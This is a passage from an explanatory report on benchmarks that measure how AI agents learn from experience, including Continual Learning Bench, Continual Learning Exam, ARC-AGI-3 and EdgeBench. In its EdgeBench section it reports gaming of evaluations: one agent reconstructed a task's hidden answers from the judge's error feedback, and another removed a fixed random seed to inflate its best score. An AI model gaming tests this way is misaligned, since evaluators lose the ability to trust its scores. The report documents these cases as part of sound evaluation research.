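Composer shows that a company can update a widely used model several times a day by training it on data from live use. Cursor had earlier used the same approach for Tab, its code-completion feature. The published results are for Composer 1.5. Cursor has since released Composer 2.5, built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. The March post does not establish that the newer models learn on the same five-hour cycle.

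The other systems in this section were research projects. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on simulated users, and Fallah and colleagues call theirs a prototype. The memory features that Anthropic and OpenAI describe for their coding agents store text and don't change the weights. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, the online shopping company Shopify said that it usually used what it learned from production to change prompts and code, not the model.

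Some companies want to go further. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, Arjun Karanam of the start-up Trajectory discusses which lessons to train into a model, which to leave in the harness, and how to learn from interactions without training on customers' data. In *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, Gradient Flow argues that most teams will first need better answers on privacy, forgetting, testing and how to undo a bad update. It expects weight updates to catch on first in valuable, high-volume work with clear feedback. Code editing fits that description much better than one company's monthly sales report.

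## Measuring improvement from experience

Suppose the company gives its assistant ten new questions about the orders database every month. The assistant answers four correctly in February and seven in June. It may have learned from four months of work, but June's questions may also have been easier, or the vendor may have switched to a better model. An agent that has learned nothing on the job can even get a perfect score if its model could already answer the questions from its training. And if the questions get harder every month, an agent's score could stay flat even though it is learning.

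To separate learning from these other causes, an evaluator can run the same agent on the same questions twice, once letting it keep its earlier experience (the stateful run) and once resetting the agent before every question (the stateless run). Any difference beyond chance comes from the experience. Guan and colleagues made this kind of comparison by running their skill tasks both in order and independently.

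### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) applies this comparison to six sequences of problems. Each sequence must meet three conditions. First, agents must start well below the best possible score, and general training must not supply what they lack. Second, the problems must share some hidden regularity, such as the layout of a database or an opponent's habits. Third, the earlier problems must produce evidence, such as error messages or failed tests, from which an agent can work out that regularity.

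Questions from an ordinary benchmark therefore don't make a suitable sequence. They are deliberately varied, so solving one helps little with the next, and a good enough model could answer them all without any prior experience. Asawa and colleagues built each sequence from scratch. Two or three specialists in the field then judged whether the work was realistic, whether knowledge would carry over from one problem to the next, and whether any improvement would be large enough to measure.

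| Sequence | Problems | The agent's job | What it can learn | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 40 | Answer questions about product reviews | Table layout and units | Correct answers with few queries |
| Software repair | 19 | Fix bugs in two Python projects | Where the relevant code and tests are | Working fixes in few steps |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Map the occupied channels from successive scans | Channels that are silent at the moment | Overlap with the true map |
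| Disease studies | 20 | Estimate survival for 36 groups of patients with a fictional disease | How traits affect survival across studies | Beating a simple average |
| Poker | 120 | Play opponents who follow fixed strategies | Each opponent's weaknesses | Profit per hand |
| Sales forecasts | 12 | Predict furniture demand at three stores | Lasting growth rates | Accuracy |

In the database sequence, the agent gets up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer earns 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries that the agent used, and a wrong answer earns 0. One question asks how many verified purchases there are in the Electronics data. A new agent has to discover that the Electronics tables have names starting with "g2" and that a column called "vrf" marks verified purchases. An agent that learned this from earlier questions needs only one query and earns 1 − 1/15, or about 0.93.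 If the new agent needs three queries, it earns 0.80.

The database also has traps for agents that generalise too quickly. Prices are in cents for Electronics but in dollars for the other two product groups, and one table contains an out-of-date average rating next to the real data.

A migration changes the database after question 20. The Electronics table gets a new column with updated prices but keeps the old price column, so an old query still runs and returns an outdated answer. Another table loses some rows and gets a name ending in "_legacy", and a new table replaces it. Because of this concept drift, an agent with detailed notes from the first half could do worse than an agent with none.

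### Calculating the gain

For a single problem, the gain is the reward in the stateful run minus the reward in the stateless run. Asawa and colleagues then put the six sequences on one scale with

normalised gain = (stateful mean − stateless mean) / (maximum − stateless mean)

If an agent averages 0.40 when the evaluator resets it before every question and 0.55 when it keeps its experience, and the maximum score is 1.00, its normalised gain is (0.55 − 0.40) / (1.00 − 0.40) = 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, which means the agent achieved a quarter of the possible improvement over its reset score.

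The division adjusts for a good agent having less room to improve. An agent that goes from 0.80 to 0.95 also improves by 0.15, but its normalised gain is 0.75 because it could have improved by at most 0.20. A negative gain means the agent did better without its experience.

Asawa and colleagues also report a normalised reward, because gain does not measure how good an agent is. The normalised reward uses the same formula as gain but always subtracts the stateless score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. An agent that scores zero therefore does as well with experience as GPT-5.4 does without it.

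### Stability and plasticity

An agent can cope with the database migration by keeping the old lessons that still hold, or by discarding everything and quickly learning the new layout. To distinguish these, Asawa and colleagues divide each sequence into stretches with constant conditions, such as the questions before the migration and those after it. The stability score is the part of the gain that comes from the first problem in each stretch, when the agent has only older experience. The plasticity score is the part that comes from all the later problems, when the agent also has some experience of the new conditions.

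Each score is the difference in mean reward on those problems, multiplied by their share of the sequence and divided by the same available improvement as before. The two scores therefore add up to the normalised gain. For example, the agent with a gain of 0.25 might have answered 40 questions in two stretches. If it averaged 0.30 on the two opening questions with its experience and 0.40 without, its stability score is

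(2/40) × (0.30 − 0.40) / 0.60 = −0.008

Its plasticity score must then be 0.258. Old lessons hurt this agent right after the change, but it recovered quickly.

The example also shows how little evidence a stability score can rest on. Only question 21 in the database sequence can reveal whether old lessons carry over, because the agent has no experience yet at question 1. Asawa and colleagues average five runs and shuffle the questions within each half so that question 21 is not always the same. Stability in this sense also doesn't measure whether the agent remembers an old skill, because the agent never returns to the original database. The poker sequence tests memory better because two of the three opponents return later.

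Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest stability score when it kept its own notepad, but adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and agents with the whole history in their context window had the highest plasticity. ACE, which revises a playbook after each task, had almost no stability, so nearly all of its small gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

### Plain context and memory systems

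Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of a model with a way of keeping experience. In the table, "plain context" means the whole history stays in the context window. The cost is for one run through all six sequences.

| How the agent kept experience | Model | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, one long conversation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $38.60 |
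| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.30 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.50 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 8.0% | $7.60 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14.30 |

The best system captured about a quarter of the improvement available to it. Plain context clearly did better than ACE, which cost more than three times as much with the same model. It also did better than the notepad with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad did better on both measures, with a gain of 9.4 per cent compared with 6.2 for plain context. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 shows why both scores are useful, because the agent learned a fair amount but ended up only slightly above GPT-5.4 with no experience.

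The comparison with Mem0, which extracts and retrieves individual memories, is much closer. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and plain context had nearly the same gain, although plain context had the higher reward. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for gain are also wide, at ±5.9 points for Mem0 and ±9.1 for plain context. The results support the claim that elaborate memory systems were not worth their extra cost here, but they don't show that plain context always learns more.

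The effect of experience varied widely between sequences, which the averages don't show. All 12 systems gained from experience on the database, radio and sales sequences. Sonnet 4.6 with plain context was already better at forecasting sales by the third forecast. Claude Code achieved 65.1 per cent of the available improvement in the sales sequence and 43.6 per cent in the database sequence. But experience lowered the scores of seven systems on the disease studies, five in poker and four in software repair.

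Some of these losses were large. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won a total of 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) when it had no memory of earlier hands, but only 115 when it had a notepad. Asawa and colleagues attribute such failures to false generalisations and outdated beliefs in the stored material. A wrong note about how an opponent plays could affect every later hand.

On the disease studies, the best overall system scored close to zero both with and without state. An agent would score zero by predicting the study's average survival for every group of patients. The specialists believed that an agent could learn the pattern from the data, but no system did. The agent receives no score after each study, so it has to detect its mistakes by comparing studies that recruited different kinds of patients and used different names for the same measurements. Because no system or person has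 yet learned the pattern this way, a gain of zero could mean either that the agents are poor learners or that 20 studies are too few.

### The leaderboard and newer models

The benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed the same 12 systems in late November 2026. None of them uses a current-generation model such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, both of which appear on other leaderboards that Snorkel AI hosts. The benchmark therefore has not measured how well today's best models learn from experience. Snorkel AI is working on human scores for some of the sequences, which would help settle whether people can learn them.

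The leaderboard's averages differ slightly from the paper's. On the leaderboard, plain context and Claude Code, both with Sonnet 4.6, share the highest gain, 0.241. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 has a higher gain than plain context (0.224 compared with 0.189) but still a lower reward. Because the ranking of memory methods changes between the two versions of the table, it is too weak a basis for choosing a method.

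### Where the gain can mislead

A system can get a large gain by doing very badly without experience. On the disease studies, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the 12 systems but also the lowest score. Its total was −0.78 with experience and −1.58 without.

The database sequence has a milder version of this problem. The stateless version of the best overall system often scored zero on a question, while the stateful version usually scored above zero. Asawa and colleagues point out that the gain comes from failures in the stateless run, not from steady improvement in the stateful one. Experience still helped the agent answer questions it would otherwise have failed. But a few facts from the first questions could produce a gain like this, so it is not evidence that the agent was still learning at question 40.

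Chance in the stateless run is another source of error. Asawa and colleagues ran the stateful version of nearly every system five times but the stateless version only once. In poker, GPT-5.4 won 96 big blinds with plain context and 73 with Mem0. In the stateless runs, with no experience to use, it won 134 and 90. The measured gain is therefore −38 for plain context and −17 for Mem0, so Mem0 looks better even though it won less. Small differences between the two harnesses may explain part of the gap between the stateless runs, but some of it is probably luck. The published error ranges reflect only the variation among the stateful runs, so they make the gains look more certain than they are.

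The sequences are also short. The longest has 120 hands of poker, and the sales sequence has 12 forecasts, whereas the company's assistant does hundreds of jobs between January and June. Short sequences favour plain context because most or all of the history fits into the context window, but a year of work would not fit.

### Memories that lower the score

In *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, Huang and Ma (2026) looked for harmful memories in three of the six sequences: the database, the disease studies and software repair. They split the material stored by four memory and skill systems, including Mem0 and ACE, into single claims. They then removed one claim at a time and tested the agent on later problems with and without it. A claim counted as harmful if the agent did worse with it and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

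Between about 12 and 33 per cent of the claims were harmful, depending on the system and the sequence. Mem0 had the lowest rates, at 12 to 13 per cent, while ACE's were 19 to 23 per cent. By chance, the test would flag only about 2.5 per cent of claims that had no effect as harmful. The test used only one model, but it is good evidence that a memory store that helps overall can still contain many harmful entries.

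Huang and Ma's own system, RIKA, is designed to keep such claims from the agent. If an agent inspects a database and finds order amounts in a certain column, RIKA makes that claim available immediately, because the database has confirmed it. RIKA withholds a general rule, such as that pending orders never count towards revenue, until evidence from several tasks supports it. It also counts evidence against a claim, and can remove one it had already accepted.

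Across all six sequences, RIKA scored higher on average than plain context with each of the four models that Huang and Ma tried. With GPT-5.4, it scored 0.232, compared with 0.183 for plain context. So a memory system can beat plain context on this benchmark, at least when its designers run the comparison. RIKA was the best method in 14 of 24 combinations of model and sequence, but it did not solve the problem in poker, where Gemini 3 Flash won 0.95 big blinds per hand with RIKA and 1.64 with no experience.

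Huang and Ma also changed the stateless control by giving all methods that use the same model one reference score, which they describe as the mean of five stateless runs. A method can no longer rank above another just because its own stateless run happened to score low. But a shared reference ignores differences between harnesses, so it is better for comparing ways of storing experience in one harness than for comparing complete products.

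### Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is larger and closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 jobs in fields such as finance, law and healthcare. Each task has five levels, each with its own assignment, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next.

In one ladder, a team's chip uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first works out which later bug fixes affect the team's version, then investigates a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review and writes a list of known faults for customers. Each assignment draws on findings from earlier ones. Other ladders depend on a user's preferences or on a method the agent has already worked out.

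Every level has a checklist, averaging 27 items, and the agent passes only if its work satisfies all of them. If it fails, the ladder ends and all the remaining levels count as failures. The agents' weights stay fixed, but their harnesses can keep memories and skills from one ladder to the next. The researchers ran all 120 ladders in the same order, once with a single submission per level and once with a second chance. In the second version, an agent that failed was told which category of the checklist it had failed and could revise its work and resubmit.

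The researchers tested 17 combinations of harness and model. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 42.2 per cent of the 600 levels with one submission and 47.7 per cent with feedback and a retry. With the retry, it finished 28 of the 120 ladders. The retry helped 16 of the 17 combinations, and the median rise was 5.3 percentage points. Even with the retry, the median combination passed the first level of 62.5 per cent of ladders but finished only 8.3 per cent.

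### What the pass rate can show

*Continual Learning Exam* reports no run with memory switched off. According to the paper, measuring the effect of retained knowledge would take a separate run that resets the harness before each task and keeps everything else the same. Without that run, the pass rate measures how much connected professional work an agent completes, but not how much of that success came from experience.

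An agent that learns nothing and has a fixed 76 per cent chance of passing any level it reaches would pass 76 per cent of first levels, 58 per cent (0.76²) of second levels, and so on. Overall, it would pass 47 per cent of levels and finish 25 per cent of ladders, close to the best system's 47.7 and 23.3 per cent. The real system's chances varied from level to level, but an agent could reach the same headline score without learning.

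The low pass rate at the fifth level also does not prove that agents fail to learn, because the average checklist grows from 19 items at the first level to 37 at the fifth. An agent that reached every level and had an independent 99 per cent chance of satisfying each item would pass 83 per cent of first levels and 69 per cent of fifth levels.

Among agents that passed the previous level, the pass rate goes up instead. With the retry, the median rises from 55.2 per cent at the second level to 80.0 per cent at the fifth. The agents could be learning, but they reach the fifth level only on ladders where they have already passed four assignments, which are probably the ladders that suit them best. The researchers say that both learning and this selection effect may be present.

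The 5.3-point rise could also have more than one cause. An agent with an even chance of passing on each try would pass 75 per cent of the time with two tries, even if it learned nothing from the first. The feedback may also have helped, and agents may have saved lessons from it for later levels. To separate these effects, the researchers would need another run in which agents got a second try but no feedback. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring only an agent's first round of attempts at each task. The agent can learn from later rounds, but the benefit counts only if it appears on a different task.

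Comparisons between harnesses have the same limitation. With the retry, the six models that ran in both harnesses passed an average of 28.2 per cent of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8 per cent in OpenClaw. Hermes-Agent may retain useful experience better, or it may run tools more reliably.

The marking also adds some uncertainty. An AI agent marks the work, and in a sample it agreed with human markers on 96.9 per cent of checklist items. With 27 items per level, that means an average of 0.8 disagreements per level, and one wrong "fail" is enough to end a ladder. The errors may cluster in a few difficult submissions, and would then affect fewer levels.

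*Continual Learning Exam* lets an evaluator start an agent partway up a ladder, with prepared versions of the files that the earlier levels would have produced. This would make a stateless control possible. One copy of the agent could do the first three levels of the chip task and then the fourth, while a fresh copy went straight to the fourth. If both started the fourth level with the same prepared files, the difference in their scores would measure what the first copy had learned beyond what those files contain.

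### Controlling how tasks are related

Comparing an agent with a stateless control measures how much experience helped on one sequence of tasks. If the gain is close to zero, the agent may be bad at learning, or the earlier tasks may have contained nothing useful for the later ones. For example, translating press releases would not help an assistant write better sales reports, however good its memory was.

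Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, address this by controlling how the tasks are related. In their "compositional" streams, a later task can reuse part of an earlier one, such as a piece of code, some evidence or a sequence of steps. For the company's assistant, such a stream might start with converting order amounts to dollars, then move to calculating one month's sales, and end with comparing two months. For comparison, they also use "naive" streams, which don't ensure that earlier work is useful later.

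The tests cover coding, research questions and language reasoning, and all the agents learn through stored memory. The naive streams did little to separate good memory designs from bad ones, while the compositional streams showed clearer differences in how well the agents picked up new lessons. Shu and colleagues also tested agents on tasks outside the stream. Gains on those tasks and in the naive streams were often small, and memory sometimes made the agents perform worse.

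Shu and colleagues ran some of the streams twice. An agent could score higher on the second pass by remembering answers to the same questions, so this improvement is weaker evidence of learning than a higher score on a new task that reuses an old method.

Most benchmarks give evaluators less information than this about their tasks. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that a benchmark may describe how its designers constructed the tasks, which indicates what kind of relationship to expect between them, without measuring how strong that relationship is. One of the exceptions in its review reports how much learning each task helps with every other task. Those figures come from one reference agent, so they could differ for an agent that learns differently.

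The order of tasks can matter as much as their content. If the assistant sees three discounted orders before any ordinary ones, it may save a rule about discounts that it later has to unlearn. An evaluator who uses only one order can't tell whether the agent learns well or the order happened to suit it. *Continual Learning Bench* shuffles problems where the sequence allows it, whereas *Continual Learning Exam* uses one fixed order for all 120 ladders. *AgentStream* (2026) turns existing benchmarks into configurable streams and compares agents given each task in isolation with agents given the tasks in sequence.

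The more realistic kind of stream depends on the job. An assistant that prepares the same sales report every month has a compositional stream, because nearly everything it learns in February is useful in March. An assistant that takes any request from anyone in the company has a stream closer to the naive kind. A vendor that reports only the gain from closely related tasks will therefore overstate how much the second assistant is likely to learn, and may not notice if the assistant's memory is making its performance worse.

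## Measuring how fast agents learn

Two assistants might both learn to answer 90 per cent of questions about the orders database correctly, one after five practice questions and the other after fifty. The first is more useful to a company that changes its systems every few months, but their final scores are the same. To measure the difference, an evaluator has to count what each agent uses while learning, such as attempts or hours.

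### Skill relative to preparation

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that AI researchers should measure how efficiently a system learns new skills instead of how skilled it is. Developers can reach almost any level of skill on a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data. Playing chess well is evidence that a person can learn other things, because people have to learn the game, but a chess program may be unable to learn anything else.

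Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Skill is how well the system performs once it has learned. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the test requires behaviour unlike the simplest behaviour that worked during practice. Priors are the share of the solution the system had at the start. Experience is the new, relevant information the system received while learning, so repeating a fact it has already absorbed adds nothing.

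If a vendor had trained its assistant on a copy of the company's database, the assistant would answer well from the first day. Its priors would be large and its generalisation difficulty close to zero, so the formula would give it a low score. An assistant that worked out the database's layout from three queries would score much higher.

Nobody can calculate these terms exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Chollet therefore recommends the simpler approach of comparing how much experience systems with similar priors need to reach a fixed level of skill. The tasks must be new to the systems and to their developers. Chollet treats efficiency in time, computing power and energy separately.

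### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built a test on this idea. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of 135 small video games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover even the aim of the game. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

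The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so a player who understood what a block did on level one can use that knowledge on level four.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished it on their first attempt. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Leaving out the people who gave up makes the baseline harder to beat.

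The score for a completed level compares the baseline h with the agent's own number of actions a. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness for these games, gives the formula that the official scoring program uses:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

If people need 10 actions, an agent that also needs 10 scores 100 per cent and one that needs 20 scores 25 per cent. An agent that needed 100 would score 1 per cent, but the foundation normally stops agents at five times the human count. The 1.15 cap prevents one lucky shortcut from making up for several bad levels.

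Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, level one counts for 1/15 of the score and level five for 5/15. An agent that plays as efficiently as people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent. An agent that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people do scores 25 per cent. A low score can therefore come from slow learning as well as from failing to finish levels.

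Only moves in the game count as actions. An agent could reason for an hour before every move without losing a point.

### From under 1 per cent to 100

The foundation, which also publishes under the name ARC Prize, now tests models in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the provider adapter, adds retained reasoning and compaction, the two settings that OpenAI tried with GPT-5.6. All scores in the table are for games that the public can't see.

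| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| About June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 had the best score in March, when the leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1 and 0.4 per cent. The figure for Opus 4.8 comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which also mentions that the prompt now invites models more clearly to carry information forward, so the standard test has changed slightly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports the perfect score in November, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, points out that it required the adapter. Mowshowitz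 (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the standard score of 70.3 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the standard harness, at 79 per cent, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

Progress over time can be measured only by comparing scores in the same column. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the official harness in the summer, when that harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent reflects better memory as well as a better model, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent, which is still a rise of 54.9 percentage points.

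How fast an agent learns depends heavily on what its harness lets it keep, as the gap between the two columns shows, since the weights are the same in both. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every effort setting, even "none". A model that loses its reasoning after each move probably has to work out much of the game again from its notes, and extra effort helps it do so.

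By the benchmark's own measure, GPT-6 Astra also learned faster than people. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after AI could solve the games. However, the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 per game attempted.

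### Whether developers can still buy the score

Chollet's formula divides by priors as well as experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions during the test. A model that practised on thousands of similar games in training would need fewer actions, and nobody could tell why from the score. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number in the puzzles, although the prompt never mentioned the colours or the name of the test.

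The private games are a partial safeguard because the foundation made them harder than the public ones and gave them different rules. They are a better safeguard against hand-tuned harnesses. Researchers at Duke University developed a harness using three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent in the Strands harness, compared with 30.16 per cent on the leaderboard. Outside teams don't normally have access to the private games, so the higher score is probably from the easier public ones. Systems built for these games can also do well on unseen ones. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 competition with 72.56 per cent, but that score reflects the designers' preparation as well as the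 system's learning.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader objection that a test built on one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class and not general intelligence. ARC Prize accepts that its games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals. When the assistant gets the total right in the company's database, for example, it receives no confirmation like the one a game gives when a level is complete.

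### A working day on one task

*EdgeBench* (2026), from the Seed research group at the Chinese company ByteDance, measures learning on work closer to real jobs. It has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional documents, formal mathematics and games. An agent has at least 12 hours for each task, and human experts spent an average of 57 hours.

One task is to recreate the published analysis of the first gravitational-wave detection from the detectors' raw data. The agent writes code in a workspace where it can freely run programs and inspect errors. To get an official result, it submits its files to a judge in a separate container. The judge runs hidden checks and returns limited feedback, such as a score for each part of the analysis. The system also grades the workspace at fixed intervals, without showing the agent the results, so researchers can track progress between submissions.

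Without this separation, an agent can learn the test's answers instead of how to do the task. In an early version of a fluid dynamics problem, the judge reported the error on each case, and one agent used those errors to work out the hidden answers. After more than 400 submissions, it had built a lookup table that scored a perfect 1.000, while the best physics-based solution scored 0.165. ByteDance's researchers revised or removed such tasks, limited how often agents could submit, and made the feedback less detailed.

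On the gravitational-wave task, GPT-5.5 started at 42.8 points out of 100 and reached 67.0 after 12 hours. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The largest jump came in the fifth hour, after the agent identified its model of the two black holes' motion as the main weakness and focused on it.

### The learning curve

Individual runs look like uneven staircases, but the average over all 134 tasks is a smooth curve that rises steeply and then flattens. *EdgeBench* describes it with

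S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

Here t is the time the agent has been working, and S(t) is the average of its best scores so far. Smax is the ceiling that the curve approaches, and tmid is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling, so a smaller tmid means a faster learner. The exponent β sets how sharply the curve rises around tmid. Apart from the ceiling, the curve is the mirror image of METR's time-horizon curve, with the agent's working time in place of human time.

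Suppose an agent has a ceiling of 60 points and a tmid of 2 hours. With β = 1, its score after 6 hours is 60/(1 + 2/6) = 45. The last column shows a steeper curve for comparison.

| Working time | Score with β = 1 | Score with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 | 12 |
| 2 hours | 30 | 30 |
| 6 hours | 45 | 54 |
| 12 hours | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| 24 hours | 55.4 | 59.6 |

With β = 1, the second half-day adds only four points. Late in a run, doubling the time roughly halves the remaining distance to the ceiling.

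The researchers derive the formula by treating a task as many small units of score, each locked or unlocked. An unlocked unit can help unlock others, as when getting a program to run makes it possible to find the next bug. Progress needs both unlocked units to build on and locked units to reach, so its speed is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the unlocked share of the attainable score. This product is 0.09 when a tenth of the score is unlocked, peaks at 0.25 when half is unlocked, and falls back to 0.09 when a tenth remains locked.

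The second step concerns time. The researchers assume that each further step in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching the agent has to do. An agent that searches at a steady rate then gets through steps of difficulty in proportion to the logarithm of time. Together the two assumptions give

dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

and the solution of this equation is the S-curve, with x = S/Smax.

The derivation also assumes that progress can spread freely through the task. If the whole task depended on one difficult proof step, the score would stay flat until the agent found that step. The average over many tasks can follow a single curve of this form only if the tasks have similar values of tmid and β.

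### Learning or repeated luck

A rising best score doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because repeated attempts can raise it by chance, just as the highest number rolled on a die can rise with more rolls. An experiment on 17 tasks therefore compared two ways for Claude Opus 4.8 to use the same 12 hours. One agent worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. The other made six two-hour attempts, starting from nothing each time, and only its best result counted. The continuous run scored 43.0 points and the restarts scored 36.1.

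This is good evidence that the agents built on earlier work, but weaker evidence that they learned general lessons, because each restart also discarded the code. An agent that has to rebuild a working program six times has less time to improve it, whether or not it learned anything general from building the first one.

Another of the researchers' experiments helps separate the effect of the code from that of the conversation. In the Ralph loop, the harness repeatedly starts a fresh agent on the same files, with a progress file that includes the judge's feedback. On 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with this method and 42.6 in one continuing session, while GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 with the loop and 26.1 in one session. The results varied a lot from task to task, but they suggest that files and good notes can preserve most of what a continuous run provides.

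A larger context window also helped. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored higher with a window of a million tokens than with 200,000, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after 12 hours. The larger window seems to have given the agent an early lead that it mostly kept. If the main benefit were remembering more of a long run, the lead should have grown as the run went on.

The context result also makes the ranking of models less certain. Across all 134 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 51.3 after 12 hours and GPT-5.5 scored 48.4. But Opus mainly ran with a million-token window, while the harness compacted GPT-5.5's context at 256,000 tokens. Opus's 2.9-point lead is smaller than the effect of the larger window on its own score.

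### How much the close fit proves

The curve accounts for at least 99.7 per cent of the variation over time in each model's average score. This close fit is weak evidence of a general law. The average of many best-so-far scores is bound to be smooth and can never go down, so many curves with three adjustable numbers would fit it closely.

*EdgeBench* also tried three other S-curves. Their typical errors were between 0.398 and 0.404 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 0.390 for the chosen curve. A straight line in logarithmic time did clearly worse, at 0.717. The worst of the three S-curves, at 0.404, belongs to a family that includes the curve for independent attempts at a single pass-or-fail task, where nothing carries over from one attempt to the next. The shape of the curve is therefore almost no evidence of learning, and the case for learning depends on the comparison with restarts.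 *EdgeBench* acknowledges that the data can't settle which S-curve is right, and prefers its own because of the derivation.

Predicting later scores is a harder test of the curve than fitting known ones. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12-hour run with a typical error below one point for every model. But there was little change left to predict, since Opus 4.8 gained only 3.2 points between the sixth hour and the twelfth. The curve also fitted runs of up to 72 hours well, but those covered only 18 tasks and two models.

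The formula describes averages, and its error grows as the number of tasks falls. So if a company's assistant stays at the same score for three hours, the company can't use the curve to decide whether to stop it. The agent on the gravitational-wave task, for example, had reached a plateau just before its largest jump.

Taking the best score so far also hides any later drop in the agent's performance. If the assistant wrote a correct sales report in the third hour and broke it in the fourth, its curve would stay flat. The derivation makes the same simplification by assuming that a unit of score, once unlocked, stays unlocked. The best score so far is a reasonable measure for a contest, where the agent can submit its best version, but it is the wrong measure for an agent that people use every day, because they get the current version.

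Chance can widen the gap between an agent's best and typical scores. While testing a task based on the dungeon game NetHack, the researchers found that an agent had removed a fixed random seed so that its results would vary more. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, and its average was 484. The researchers then tightened the tests for tasks with random outcomes. Evaluators who want to detect forgetting still have to record the latest score as well as the best.

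### Is learning speed doubling every three months?

The best-known claim in *EdgeBench* is that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. The paper defines learning speed as the average number of points an agent gains in two hours. It measures this on 18 tasks where the models had similar scores on their first attempt, about 7 out of 100, so that a model would not seem to learn quickly just because it started with a high score. The gain grew roughly eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

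Eightfold growth is three doublings, which would mean one every 74 days. The slower estimate, a doubling every three months, comes from a trend line through the two best models at each point in time. The trend line covers well under a year, so one unusually good or bad model could shift it noticeably.

A ratio also exaggerates small differences when the older model's gain is small. If the older model had gained 4 points and the newer one 32, learning speed would have grown eightfold, but if the older model had gained 5, it would have grown 6.4-fold. These tasks also limit how long the trend can last. An agent that starts at 7 can gain at most 93 points, so a gain of 32 could double only once more.

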